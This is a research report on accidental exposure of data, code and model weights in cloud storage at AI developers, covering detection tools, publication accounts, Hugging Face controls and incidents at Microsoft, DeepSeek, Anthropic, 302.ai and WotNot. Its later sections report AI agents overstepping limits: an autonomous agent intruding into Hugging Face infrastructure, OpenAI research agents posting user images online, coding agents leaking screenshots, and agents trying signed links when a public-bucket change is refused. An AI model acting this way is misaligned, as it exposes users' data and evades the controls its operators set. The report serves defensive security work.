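The slow team's ten days are realistic. Andrew found that in the year to July 2026, organizations with more than 10,000 employees took around 10 days to fix cloud problems. Small organizations took 7 to 16 days. Those with 1,000 to 5,000 employees were the slowest, at 35 days, probably because they have complex systems and too few staff to look after them.

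Tamnoon (2026) reports much longer delays. It analyzed 14.86 million alerts from CSPM and related products at hundreds of large organizations. The critical alerts that people had closed took 150 days on average, and 53% of all alerts were still open in May 2026. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks had earlier found a much lower average than either company's, 145 hours across more than 1,300 organizations, according to VentureBeat's *Security teams take an average of 6 days to resolve alerts*.

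The samples and the kinds of alert differ, which may explain much of the gap. Tamnoon includes software flaws, which took 282 days on average and often must wait for a supplier's patch. It also counts an alert as closed if someone grants an exception or changes the rule, so some of the problems behind its "closed" alerts still exist. Tamnoon sells help with fixing alerts, so it has an interest in showing that customers are slow. None of these averages is specific to public buckets.

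Changing the setting takes little time. Perez and colleagues blame the delays on large backlogs, difficulty finding the owner of a resource, and uncertainty about what a change might break. Public access to buckets was the most common critical alert in their data, which came only from AWS. The products cannot identify which of those buckets are public on purpose unless someone supplies that information.

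A company can act much faster once it knows an exposure is real. In September 2022, the security company SOCRadar told Microsoft about a public Azure bucket with data on customers and prospective customers. Microsoft closed it within several hours, according to SOCRadar's account, which CrowdStrike cites.

### How quickly outsiders find open storage and use leaked keys

For *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023), Izhikevich, Savage and colleagues opened 112 decoy S3 buckets for six months in 2022 and filled them with fake client lists, mailboxes and keys. Someone listed the contents of one bucket within 40 minutes. The first download came after 27 days, and the average time to a first download was 78 days.

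A bucket's name greatly affected how much attention it drew. Buckets named after Tesla drew the most, while few visitors found those with random names, even when the researchers had leaked the names online. In a second, month-long test, the researchers named 120 buckets after large companies. Those named after technology companies attracted visitors from an average of 28 internet addresses, compared with 4 for those named after business services companies. The two named after Nvidia, which makes AI chips, attracted visitors from 44 addresses each. Eight visitors then used login details from a decoy file to try to get into another server. An AI developer that puts its own name in its bucket names should expect similar attention.

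Orca Security's *2023 Honeypotting in the Cloud Report* (2023) shows how much faster outsiders reach a public bucket when they don't have to guess its name. The company, which sells cloud security, made 13 buckets public, and visitors found only one of them without help. It then posted the names of nine buckets on public sites. The first visitor arrived within an hour, and visitors had reached six buckets within three hours. Someone used an AWS key from one of the buckets eight hours after the first visit to the buckets. When the company published a key on GitHub, someone used it within two minutes. The report calls these visitors attackers, but at least one was a scanner run by GitGuardian.

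A small test in May 2026 suggests that thieves now automate the whole process of stealing and using cloud keys. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) describes decoy AWS keys on a server made to look like AI infrastructure. In six cases, someone used a key 30 to 105 seconds after reading it, and in a seventh, 37 minutes after. Amazon's activity logs usually arrive 5 to 15 minutes after an event, so an alert based on them would have come too late in the six fast cases.

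The table compares these times with the prompt team's exposure windows.

| Exposure | Measured time | Daily scan (17 hours) | Event-driven check (5¼ hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open bucket, name guessed | First download after 27 days | In time | In time |
| Open bucket, name posted online | First visit within 1 hour | Too late | Too late |
| Key inside an open bucket | First use 8 hours after access | Too late | In time only if the owner also replaces the key |
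| Key on GitHub | First use within 2 minutes | Too late | Too late |

CSPM therefore helps most with an open bucket that nobody has linked to. In the 2022 test, even the slow team would have closed such a bucket before the first download, but a team that took 150 days would not have. The time available may have shrunk since, because attackers now use language models to guess bucket names, as Microsoft described in 2025. Checking settings is too slow for a leaked key, so the owner has to rely on the other controls.

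### Whether CSPM users have fewer exposures

No published study appears to compare organizations that use CSPM with similar ones that don't. The figures from Tamnoon and Intruder come only from organizations that already had a product checking their settings, so they can't show what would have happened without one. A fair comparison would also need to account for security budgets, because companies with larger budgets tend to buy more tools and hire more people to respond.

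Some evidence shows that detection alone does not prevent breaches. SC Media reports a 2025 study by ZEST in which 62% of cloud breaches involved risks that security teams had detected but not fixed. That figure leaves out breaches that teams prevented by fixing the problem, so it is little help in estimating how much CSPM prevents. A June 2026 survey, Cloud Security Alliance's *Over 80% of Organizations That Miss 24-Hour Patch Window Report Security Incidents* (2026), links slower repairs with more incidents, but it covers software flaws, not storage settings.

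The closest evidence on storage comes from *Stratosphere* (2023), a study of public buckets based on 2020 data. Strangers had left warnings for the owners in some writable buckets. A month after the study's first scan, buckets with a warning were 1.3 times as likely as others to have become private or disappeared. The effect is modest, but a text file in a bucket is easy to overlook, and an alert that reaches the right engineer should work better.

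Cloud providers' own warnings can't replace continuous checks. Amazon warned Izhikevich and colleagues about only two of their 120 company-named buckets, nine days after the test began. In the *Stratosphere* study, Amazon warned the researchers only after their decoy buckets had been open for four months, and no other provider warned them.

### What CSPM misses

A CSPM product can't list signed links, because Azure keeps no record of them. It would not have found the link that exposed 38 terabytes by checking Microsoft's cloud inventory. It could still have flagged the storage account, which accepted keys and held sensitive data. The pseudocode rule would have raised that alert if a person or tool had identified the employees' backups as sensitive.

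Continuous checking also misses cloud accounts that nobody has connected to the checking tool. A research team might open one on a company credit card to get processors quickly, then leave checkpoints there when the project ends. Comparing the list of connected accounts with the company's cloud bills and expense claims can reveal some of these accounts.

Old backups are especially easy to lose track of. *Your Cloud May Be Secure, But Are Your Backups?* (Hammack, 2026) describes a 4-terabyte database backup that Neo Security found open to the public on Azure. The researchers spent days tracing it to the accounting firm EY, then needed 15 attempts to reach the right team. EY fixed the problem quickly and said that no client data was affected. Hammack, who works for a CSPM seller, recommends searching for storage continuously, but a CSPM product can find storage only in accounts it can reach.

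Outside services such as Hugging Face need their own checks, because a product connected only to AWS, Azure and Google Cloud won't report a model that an employee has made public there.

### Repairing settings automatically

Some products fix the exposure automatically. AWS's service supports automated repairs, Google Cloud's *Cloud storage threats* lists a ready-made procedure for public buckets, and Microsoft says Azure Policy can alter a resource before or after a change.

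If an event-driven check takes 15 minutes and the repair takes one, the exposure window falls from 5¼ hours to 16 minutes. A stranger with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could still copy 120 gigabytes in that time, about the size of a model with 60 billion weights at two bytes each. It is therefore safer to block the public setting before it takes effect than to detect and repair it afterward.

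Automatic repair can also do damage. Software that turns off account keys could stop training jobs and leave expensive processors idle until someone works out why. If it blocks public access to a bucket during the planned release of a dataset, people trying to download the data get errors. Tamnoon reports that failed repairs have left many organizations afraid to change systems that nobody fully understands.

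Whether to repair a setting automatically or send an alert depends on how likely the repair is to break something useful. Automatic repair suits a newly public bucket labelled as private weights, because few legitimate jobs depend on anonymous access to it. For account keys, an alert with a named owner and a deadline makes more sense, because the team needs to check which programs use the keys before turning them off. In both cases, the software should save the previous setting so that an engineer can restore it quickly.

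Repairs may not last if an automated script created the setting, so someone has to correct the script as well. Otherwise, each time a team deploys its systems, the script can reopen the bucket and expose the files for another 16 minutes until the repair software closes it.

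## Keeping published files in separate accounts

Even when software repairs a bad setting within minutes, strangers may have time to copy the exposed files. An organization can limit what they find by using a publication account, a separate cloud or storage account that holds only files cleared for release. An over-broad link or leaked key to that account then exposes nothing private.

Microsoft recommends that Azure customers who need anonymous access move their public buckets into storage accounts reserved for that purpose and turn anonymous access off in all their other accounts. More generally, AWS says that using dedicated accounts can keep the effects of a misconfiguration or an attack within one account.

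### What one mistake exposes

A team could also keep its public files in a separate folder or bucket, which takes less work. The table compares the options on Azure by what a stranger could read after a single mistake. A subscription is Azure's version of a cloud account.

| Mistake | Separate folder | Separate bucket | Separate storage account | Separate subscription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone opens the public files' whole bucket to everyone | Every file in the bucket | Cleared files | Cleared files | Cleared files |
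| An account key or account SAS for the public files leaks | Every file in the storage account | Every file in the storage account | Cleared files | Cleared files |
| A thief steals the login of a publisher who can read the whole subscription | Every file in the subscription | Every file in the subscription | Every file in the subscription | Cleared files |

A separate folder is the weakest way to keep public files apart from private ones. In most object storage, a folder is only the first part of a file's name, so anyone with access to the bucket can open every folder in it. A separate bucket solves that problem, but an account SAS link can cover every bucket in the storage account. The public files need their own storage account, with its own keys, to limit what a leaked link of this type exposes.

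AWS and Google Cloud have no storage accounts, so the strongest boundary there is a separate cloud account. A leaked AWS key gives its holder one user's permissions, and a user who exists only in the publication account cannot read training data in other accounts unless someone grants them access.

When Microsoft released image-recognition models, the link it published covered every bucket in one storage account, so giving the models their own bucket would not have protected the employees' backups. If the models had been in their own storage account, the same mistake would have exposed only files that Microsoft was giving away. Wiz says, more cautiously, that separation could have limited the exposure. The storage account's name, robustnessws4285631339, suggests that it was a project's working storage ("ws" may stand for "workspace"), where private files tend to accumulate.

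A separate account would not have stopped strangers from changing the models, because the link also allowed writing, as did the PC Manager links that Trend Micro examined. Public access to a publication account therefore needs to be read-only.

### A release path, step by step

The account protects private files only if they never get into it. Suppose a team wants to publish two files of benchmark results, 40 megabytes in total, from a folder that also contains a 14-gigabyte unreleased model. The release could go like this:

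1. A researcher asks to publish the results and says how long they should stay available.
2. The person responsible for the files approves the request.
3. The researcher lists both files by their full names, with the size and checksum of each. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if the contents change. The owner confirms that the list matches what they approved.
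4. A program scans the two files for credentials and personal data, and looks inside any archives.
5. An identity that does nothing else copies the two files to the publication account.
6. The program recalculates the checksums from the copies and compares them with the list.
7. An administrator makes the copies readable by anyone, without letting the public change them or browse the rest of the bucket.
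8. On a date set at the start, the owner decides whether to keep the files up.

Requiring an exact list of files keeps an unreleased model out. If the researcher could enter a folder name instead, the program would copy everything in that folder, including anything a colleague added after the owner's approval. File sizes are a useful cross-check because the owner can read them without special software. An owner who expects 40 megabytes but sees 14 gigabytes will probably ask why.

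An unreleased model's weights could pass the scan, so it can't replace the owner's judgement. The approver should be someone who knows the project, because a central security team would see only a list of file names, many as uninformative as "run-412".

The identity that copies files is the only connection between private and public storage, since it needs access to both. It should be able to read from only a holding bucket, where the team places approved files, and write to only the publication account. Someone who stole its credentials could publish whatever was in the holding bucket or replace released files, but could not read the training data. Identities that belong to the publication account should have no access to private accounts.

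Replacing a released model is still a serious attack, but the owner can make it easier to detect by publishing the checksums separately from the model, such as in the accompanying paper. An attacker who can overwrite a model can also overwrite a checksum stored beside it.

### Exempting one account from the block

An organization-wide public-access block would also stop the publication account from serving files, so administrators have to exempt that account. They can't exempt just one bucket or relax a single setting, because AWS's organization policy applies to whole accounts and controls all four settings together.

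If a research account has 200 buckets and one of them is public, the organization has to exempt the whole account from its policy against public access to keep that bucket working. The other 199 then depend on settings that the account's own administrators can change. If the team moves the public bucket to a publication account, the organization's policy can cover all 199 private ones.

A policy attached to the whole organization would reach the publication account too. A simple arrangement is to divide the accounts into two groups, which AWS calls organizational units, and attach the policy to only one of them:

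```
Organization
|
|-- Private unit        (policy attached: public access blocked)
|     |-- training
|     |-- research
|     |-- logs and backups
|
|-- Publication unit    (no policy attached)
      |-- releases
```

A new account in the private unit inherits the block. However, if someone creates a training account in the publication unit by mistake, or moves one there, that account has no central protection. Few people should be able to move accounts between units, and the security team should get an alert when anyone changes where the policy applies. AWS says that its logging service, CloudTrail, can track when someone attaches the policy and whether it is in force in each account.

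An administrator in the private unit who tries to change the account's block gets an error. According to AWS, the error message gives an organizational policy as the reason. The organization should provide its own instructions for publishing a file properly, because the message can't include them.

Within the publication account, the four settings work separately again. An administrator can block public ACLs and allow public access only through bucket policies, so an auditor has one policy to read per bucket. Any bucket that isn't ready for the public can keep all four settings on.

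On Google Cloud, administrators exempt a project by setting its public access prevention to "false". The exempted project should be new and empty. Google Cloud warns that files saved while prevention was on may become public when it ends if their bucket has an old public grant. A team that exempts a project it has used for years could therefore publish files that nobody has reviewed.

On Azure, administrators can exclude the publication storage account from the rule that denies anonymous access. They should also turn off its account keys, which anonymous downloads don't need.

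### Publishing through Hugging Face

Many developers release models through a hosting site, where their cloud provider's settings have no effect. On Hugging Face, a developer can set up an organization, which is a shared account for its staff, and use it much like a publication account. The most important settings are the default visibility of new repositories, the roles of members, and the tokens that programs use to sign in.

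If a program creates a repository without specifying its visibility, the repository gets the organization's default. According to a comment in the code of a Hugging Face library, this default is typically public, except for some organizations on the Enterprise plan. Among the settings on Hugging Face's paid plans, "Private only" suits releases best because it requires an administrator to take a deliberate last step.

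Storage prices may encourage the opposite habit. Hugging Face's *Storage limits* says the site offers free storage for public repositories and bills for private ones above a free allowance. A team short of money therefore has a reason to make a large repository public or keep it public.

Members of a Hugging Face organization can have one of four roles. According to the company's *Access control in organizations*, a "contributor" can create repositories and change only those, while someone with the "write" role can change others too. *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups* describes how to divide repositories among teams by putting them in resource groups. Only a group's members can see its private repositories, but everyone can see its public ones, so a group doesn't protect a model that someone has made public by mistake. Anyone with the write role in a group can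 delete or rename any of its repositories, so few people should have that role in the group that holds released models.

Tokens need attention even if the roles are right. Ordinary tokens come in "read" and "write" versions, and a read token opens every private repository its owner can read, in any organization they belong to. Fine-grained tokens can be limited to particular repositories. Hugging Face's *Tokens Management* sets out three policies:

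| Policy | Ordinary tokens | Fine-grained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Accepted | Accepted |
| Fine-grained only | Refused | Accepted |
| Administrator approval | Refused | Accepted once an administrator approves them |

Under the default policy, a separate organization for releases does little to limit the damage from a leaked token. If a researcher belongs to both the release organization and the private one, an ordinary read token leaked from a release script also gives access to the private models. The private organization should therefore block ordinary tokens.

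Hugging Face's *Changelog* announced on 12 June 2026 that Enterprise customers could now use service accounts, which belong to the organization and can use only fine-grained tokens. Developers could use one of these accounts to copy files for release, which would keep employees' personal tokens out of the process entirely.

Four days earlier, Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) had introduced a method that needs no stored token, so the release script contains no long-lived credential that someone could leak. According to Hugging Face's *User access tokens*, an automated job on a service such as GitHub proves its identity at the start of each run and receives a short-lived token from Hugging Face, which can be limited to one repository.

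A leaked Hugging Face token is easier to cancel than an Azure account key. Anyone who finds the token can submit it to a public address, without signing in, and it stops working everywhere. A secret scanner can do this automatically. Administrators on the Enterprise plan can also revoke a member's token, but only for their own organization, so a thief could still use it elsewhere.

Intruders can also break into the hosting site itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that in July an autonomous AI agent system got into part of the company's production infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, but when it published the report on 16 July, it was still checking whether the incident had affected customers' data. Developers that don't need to share unreleased weights through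 an outside site can avoid this risk by keeping them in their own storage until release day.

### Anthropic's unpublished drafts

Keeping files in separate storage doesn't ensure that they are ready for release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, exposed internal material twice in March 2026 through systems it used for publishing.

The earlier exposure involved the content management system for the company's website. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to Anthropic's blog were open to the public. Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, counted the files at Fortune magazine's request. Anyone who knew how to query the system could get the files without logging in.

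Everything staff uploaded to the system was public unless they marked it private. Many of the files were unused banners and logos, but some were sensitive. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) describes a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, then unreleased, which warned of serious cybersecurity risks. Another document gave details of a private retreat for European chief executives.

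Anthropic closed public access after Fortune contacted it. The company blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said its AI tools were not at fault. It described the files as early drafts and said they did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems or customer data. If that is accurate, keeping the website's files apart from the company's other data limited the damage. Nobody reported any model weights among the files.

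The release path above would have kept the drafts elsewhere until someone approved them for publication. Making uploads private by default would also have helped, because forgetting to change the setting would then have hidden a finished page instead of exposing a draft. A program outside the company's network could also regularly request the system's files without logging in and compare the results with the list of published pages. This check would have found thousands of files that belonged to no published page.

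### The Claude Code package

On 31 March, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, its coding agent, through npm, a public registry for software packages. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* reports that the package contained a source map, a debugging file that links the compact code a computer runs to the original source code. The source map pointed to an archive of the original code, which outsiders could download from Anthropic's object storage on Cloudflare's R2 service. The archive held about 1,900 files and more than 512,000 lines of code.

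Security researcher Chaofan Shou found the file and posted about it online. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, copies spread across GitHub within hours. They revealed dozens of features that Anthropic had apparently built but not released. The leaked code still had its variable names and comments, so it was much easier to read than the compact code already in every copy of the program. InfoQ quotes a commenter who thought the damage was small because users already had the compact version.

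Anthropic blamed the leak on a human mistake in packaging the release and denied that it was a security breach. It also said the leak involved no sensitive customer data or credentials. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that the leak did not include Claude's model weights. Nolan describes the mistake slightly differently from Axios and InfoQ, saying that Anthropic appeared to have uploaded the original code to npm itself.

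Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Fortune that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied that anyone had bypassed them. If Anthropic is right, staff followed the safeguards and the file still got out, so reminding staff to follow them would not prevent a repeat. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its original code in a similar way in February 2025.

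InfoQ lists several simple ways to keep a source map out of a package. A developer can list the file types to exclude or, more safely, the files to include, so that a new kind of file stays out until somebody adds it. This protection matters here because, according to InfoQ, the software Anthropic used generates source maps by default. A developer can also do a trial run that shows a package's contents without publishing it. A program could compare that output with the approved list and stop the release if they differ.

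A check of file names alone would miss a link inside an approved file, so the program should also look for web addresses in the package and try to open each one without a credential. If an address on the company's storage returns a file that isn't on the approved list, the release should stop.

The archive should not have been available to strangers, and none of the three reports explains why it was. If the bucket allowed anonymous access, turning that off would have made the address in the source map useless. If the address was a signed link, the archive would have stayed available until the link expired or someone cancelled it. Either way, a developer that uses R2 has to secure it separately from its other cloud storage.

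| Exposure | What went wrong | Release check that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Website drafts | Uploads were public unless someone marked them private | Keep drafts private until approval; compare what outsiders can fetch with the list of published pages |
| Claude Code source | The package included a debugging file that led to an open archive | Publish only listed files; test every address in the package without a credential |

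### What separation costs

Storing a second copy of the published files is usually cheap. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, a second copy of a five-terabyte dataset costs $100 a month. A second copy of a petabyte would cost $20,000 a month, and a team might publish straight from its working storage to avoid paying that. The team could instead move the dataset to the publication account and have its own training jobs read the public copy, as long as those jobs check the files against the original checksums.

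Delay is the bigger problem. A researcher with a conference deadline won't want to wait a week for approval when they can create a signed link in a minute. If the organization has blocked signed links and public buckets, the researcher can still upload the files to a personal Hugging Face account, where the organization's settings don't apply. A strict process could therefore lead some researchers to release files where nobody checks them.

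The approved route has to be quick enough that people choose it. An organization could release code and small tables of results automatically if the scan finds nothing, and save human review for model weights and for datasets that contain information about people. It should also track how long requests take and search for releases that bypassed the process. If one team has several, the process is most likely too slow for the team's work, and punishing the researchers would only encourage them to hide future ones.

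A small team of, say, five researchers can set up a second storage account with its keys disabled, list the files to be published, and ask a colleague to read the list before anything is uploaded. It doesn't need a committee or a custom copying program. Reading the list should take a few minutes for most releases. This check matters more than the review date at the end of the process, because taking files down doesn't remove copies other people have already made.

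## How well the controls work at AI developers

Each of the five controls covers some routes to exposure and misses others, so it makes sense to test them together against past exposures. Six incidents at AI companies have enough published detail for this. Two of them, at DeepSeek and 302.ai, need some explanation first.

### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025, soon after the Chinese developer DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with its R1 reasoning model, Wiz examined what outsiders could reach on DeepSeek's network. The researchers found about 30 internet-facing subdomains, most of them harmless, such as the chatbot page and the documentation.

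They then checked ports, or numbered entry points, other than the two that websites normally use. Two of these were open and led to a ClickHouse database, a type that companies often use to store and analyze logs. It had no password, so anyone could type queries into a web page that came with the database, and one short query listed everything in it. One table held more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January, with users' chats, secret keys and details of internal systems in plain text.

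Visitors had full control of the database, so they could have altered it as well as read it. Depending on its settings, they might also have been able to read passwords and other files on the server. Wiz says it ran no intrusive queries, and DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it. One of the database's two addresses began with "dev", which suggests that users' chats had reached a development system.

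### 302.ai's open storage

302.ai is an intermediary that gives customers access to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews reported that one of 302.ai's Azure buckets was open to outsiders. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026), the bucket held 17.6 million files totalling 22.72 terabytes. The files included more than 144,000 chat logs, some with home addresses and dates of birth, and more than 26,000 ZIP files of conversation data. Some logs came from a manufacturer's customer-support chatbot, so the people affected may never have heard of 302.ai.

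The data went offline after Cybernews contacted the company. Cybernews found no evidence that criminals had copied it.

Cybernews described the bucket as publicly accessible and thought the exposure was probably accidental, but could not be certain how it had happened. The bucket may have allowed anonymous access, or someone may have leaked a signed link to it. Other coverage does not settle the question. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) gives the same file count, while *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an open database.

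The bucket may have been public because 302.ai used it to deliver generated media to users, though no report confirms this. Images, videos and audio made up about 98% of the data by size, and an open bucket is an easy way to deliver such files. If so, the chat logs became public because they were stored in the same bucket as files meant for the web.

### Six incidents against five controls

The sixth incident involves WotNot, an Indian company that helps businesses build chatbots. *AI chatbot startup WotNot leaks 346,000 files, including passports and medical records* (Cluley, 2024) describes a misconfigured Google Cloud bucket that Cybernews found on 27 August 2024. WotNot had changed the bucket's policies for "a specific use case" and left it open.

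The table estimates what each control would have done if the company had already set it up correctly on every cloud account it used. "Finds later" means the control could have reported the problem after it began.

| Incident | Public-access block | Limits on keys and links | Secret scanning | CSPM | Publication account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft link, 2020–2023 | No effect: the link carried a valid signature | Stops: the link fails when keys are off | Finds later: a scan did find it | Finds later: the account accepted keys and held sensitive files | Limits: the backups would be elsewhere |
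| WotNot bucket, 2024 | Stops: unless the project had an exemption | No effect: visitors needed no credential | No effect: no credential leaked | Finds later: the setting was visible | Unknown: depends on the "use case" |
| DeepSeek database, 2025 | No effect: it wasn't object storage | No effect: visitors needed no credential | Limits: could find keys in the logs | Unknown: depends on where the database ran | No effect: this wasn't a release |
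| Anthropic drafts, 2026 | No effect: the files were in an outside tool | No effect: visitors needed no credential | No effect: no credential leaked | No effect: the files were in an outside tool | Stops: drafts stay elsewhere until approval |
| Claude Code source, 2026 | Unknown: the package may have contained the code | No effect: the package was public | No effect: no credential leaked | Unknown: could report the bucket but not the package | Stops: the debugging file isn't on the release list |
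| 302.ai bucket, 2026 | Unknown: stops only anonymous access | Unknown: stops only a leaked link | Unknown: helps only if a link leaked | Finds later: if it identifies the chats as sensitive | Unknown: depends on why the bucket was open |

These ratings are judgements made with hindsight, and six public incidents can't represent all the incidents that didn't become public. The ratings also assume that people use the controls properly. For example, the two "stops" under publication accounts depend on somebody checking an exact list of files before each release.

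No single control would have prevented more than two of the six incidents, and none would clearly have prevented the exposures at DeepSeek or 302.ai. A scanner and a CSPM product alone would have prevented none of the six, although they might have shortened several.

The Claude Code row depends on whether the package itself contained the source code. InfoQ describes only a pointer to Anthropic's storage, but Trend Micro found that the debugging file contained the complete source. It gives the file's size as 59.8 megabytes, which is more than enough for 512,000 lines of code, since these would take up about 20 megabytes at 40 characters a line. If Trend Micro is right, closing the storage bucket would not have prevented the leak.

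A password or a firewall rule blocking connections from the internet would have kept strangers out of DeepSeek's database. The company could also have found the exposed database by listing its web addresses and testing their ports from outside, as Wiz did. This check works even if nobody has connected the right account to a CSPM product, so it suits companies whose systems change faster than their records.

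### Datasets too large to scan often

Wiz argued after the Microsoft exposure that AI work needs extra safeguards because so many engineers now handle massive amounts of training data. Large data volumes particularly weaken secret scanning and data classification, because both have to read files. OpenAI can keep an exabyte in one Azure storage account, which would take almost four months to read at 100 gigabytes a second.

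Scanning a sample of files is faster than scanning them all but is likely to miss rare items. If one file in a million contains a working key, a random sample of 10,000 files has about a 1% chance of including one. A developer can avoid most repeat work by scanning each file when it arrives, and again only if it changes. Data volume affects checks of settings much less, because a storage bucket has one set of permissions regardless of its size.

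Activity logs also become expensive, because Azure's charges for them rise with the number of requests, and training jobs can make many. A cheaper approach is to first check Azure's metrics, which cover up to 93 days by default, and then turn on detailed logging only for storage accounts that receive requests with signed links.

### Short projects and default storage

Machine-learning tools create storage that was not designed to hold secrets. Azure Machine Learning workspaces use account keys by default, so even a quick experiment can add another key to protect. The easiest fix is to change the template that creates workspaces so that new ones start without keys.

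Storage may remain after a project ends. Microsoft said the workstation backups in its exposed storage belonged to two former employees. Abandoned storage makes cloud security posture management (CSPM) less effective because alerts have no obvious recipient. Developers could give each storage account a named owner and an end date, and transfer ownership to the team's manager when the owner leaves.

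Keeping less data also reduces the damage from an exposure. Daily Security Review's *Popular AI Chatbots Leak Sensitive User Data from Unsecured Server* describes an exposure at Vyro AI, which makes the image generator ImagineArt. The server held logs from live and development systems, but only a few days' worth at a time. Someone who visited once could copy much less than from a full archive, though someone who came back every few days could have collected far more.

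### Collaborators, contractors and accounts nobody manages

Researchers share large datasets across teams and companies, and Wiz recommends clear rules for sharing them with outsiders. Frequent sharing weakens two controls. Public-access blocks don't cover access granted to a named partner, and network perimeters need an exception for each partner.

Contractors may use their own tools, where the developer's settings don't apply. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI, a data-labelling company, had left confidential training documents for clients including Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. A developer can specify in the contract where its data may be stored, but it also needs a way to check that the contractor complies.

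Developers can plant decoy credentials in their data to detect leaks. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) summarizes a test by the security company Dragos. Between July and November 2026, Dragos researchers sent about two million prompts to popular AI services, each containing unique web addresses and decoy credentials. Third parties later visited the addresses and used the AWS credentials. Dragos reported evidence that some providers had suffered intrusions and that others had accessed customers' prompts without permission. A developer could put a different decoy in each contractor's copy of a dataset to learn which copy had leaked.

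Acquisitions bring in cloud accounts that the central team did not set up. EY, which left a 4-terabyte backup exposed on Azure, told The Register that the problem was confined to a company its Italian business had acquired. An organization-wide block on public access does not cover such an account until it joins the organization, so it makes sense to check for anything that needs to stay public and then connect the account early.

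Employees can also publish internal tools without using the company's cloud. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible assets made with AI coding tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026) reports that researchers could open 35,578 Grok-built apps without signing in. Some exposed internal data from X, the social network that shares an owner with Grok. A company can look for such apps by searching common hosting services for its own name, and it can offer staff an approved place to publish small tools behind a login.

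### Coding agents

Coding agents can create storage, write code and publish it within minutes, sometimes without a person reading the result. They cause some leaks that existing controls were not designed for.

In *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, Corvin (2026) reports that coding agents put more than 13,000 images into public repositories. Some showed customer records or unreleased features. Scanners that search text for key patterns would miss a customer record in a screenshot. A team could have its agents save images to private storage and block them from adding image files to public repositories.

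None of the five controls covers a recent case at OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Agents Posted 53 User Images Online* (2026), research agents posted user-provided images to outside hosting sites. OpenAI says it can't trace the images to individual users. The agents could post them because they had access to both the images and the internet. Restricting the agents to approved sites would address this more directly than any storage setting.

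Organization-wide blocks work on agents because the cloud provider refuses an agent's request to make a bucket public, just as it would refuse an engineer's. The agent may then try another method, such as a signed link, so it should run under its own identity with permission to read only the files its task needs. The separate identity also gives investigators a record of what each agent did.

### How exceptions accumulate

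WotNot's "specific use case" was in effect an exception: somebody changed the bucket's access policy to allow it and didn't check what else the change had opened. WotNot closed the bucket more than two months after Cybernews reported the problem, according to Cluley.

On AWS and Google Cloud, the administrators who control the organization's policies grant exemptions from the public-access block, and these last until someone removes them. Azure Policy exemptions can have an expiry date, but a storage account made public under one stays public after that date until someone changes the setting.

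Exceptions accumulate even if staff close most of them. Suppose a company grants ten a month, each needed for one month, and staff forget to close two of the ten. After three years, 72 unneeded exceptions will be open. If staff forget only one in ten, there will still be 36.

An expiry date helps only if somebody reviews the renewal. When Microsoft's original link expired, the team replaced it with one valid for 30 years, and nobody was required to check whether the new link needed to cover the whole storage account.

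A workable rule is that the person who requests an exception can't approve it, and that a renewal needs the same approval as the original. The request should name the files and give an end date. On that date, a program should close the access and tell the owner, because removing the exception may not close access that is already open. If people request exceptions for the same purpose month after month, the company probably needs a publication account or a better way to share files with partners.

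### What security frameworks and official guidance require

Most published commitments on AI security are about preventing theft of model weights. The standard reference is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues. It describes 38 attack methods and five security levels, ranging from stopping amateurs to stopping the most capable states. Some of the attacks exploit incorrect configuration or extra copies with weaker protection, both of which can result from an accident. The report recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems.

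Anthropic adopted stricter protection for model weights in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The measures included requiring two people to approve access to weights and limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. A speed limit helps against mistakes as well as theft. With a limit of 10 megabytes a second, someone could copy about 0.6 terabytes in 17 hours, compared with 7.7 terabytes over a one-gigabit connection. But the limit doesn't protect a checkpoint that a researcher has already copied to an ordinary storage bucket.

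The EU is more explicit about accidents. Recital 115 of its AI Act, which explains the law's cybersecurity requirements for the most powerful general-purpose models, lists both "accidental model leakage" and theft. The accompanying General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) asks developers of these models to keep a register of every place they store unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, and raise an alert when someone copies them to an unmanaged device. A good register would make CSPM more useful by identifying the weights that classification software can't recognize.

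Encryption protects weights in an open bucket only if the developer encrypts them before uploading and keeps the key elsewhere. That way, a stranger who downloads the file can't use it.

Guidance on training data is separate and less specific. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partners in several countries published *AI Data Security*. It recommends classifying data, controlling access, encrypting files and deleting them securely. However, it mainly discusses the risks of unreliable data sources, deliberate tampering and changes in data over time, and addresses accidental publication only indirectly.

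| Document | Model weights | Training data | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND report | Main subject | Outside its focus | Covered through misconfiguration and extra copies |
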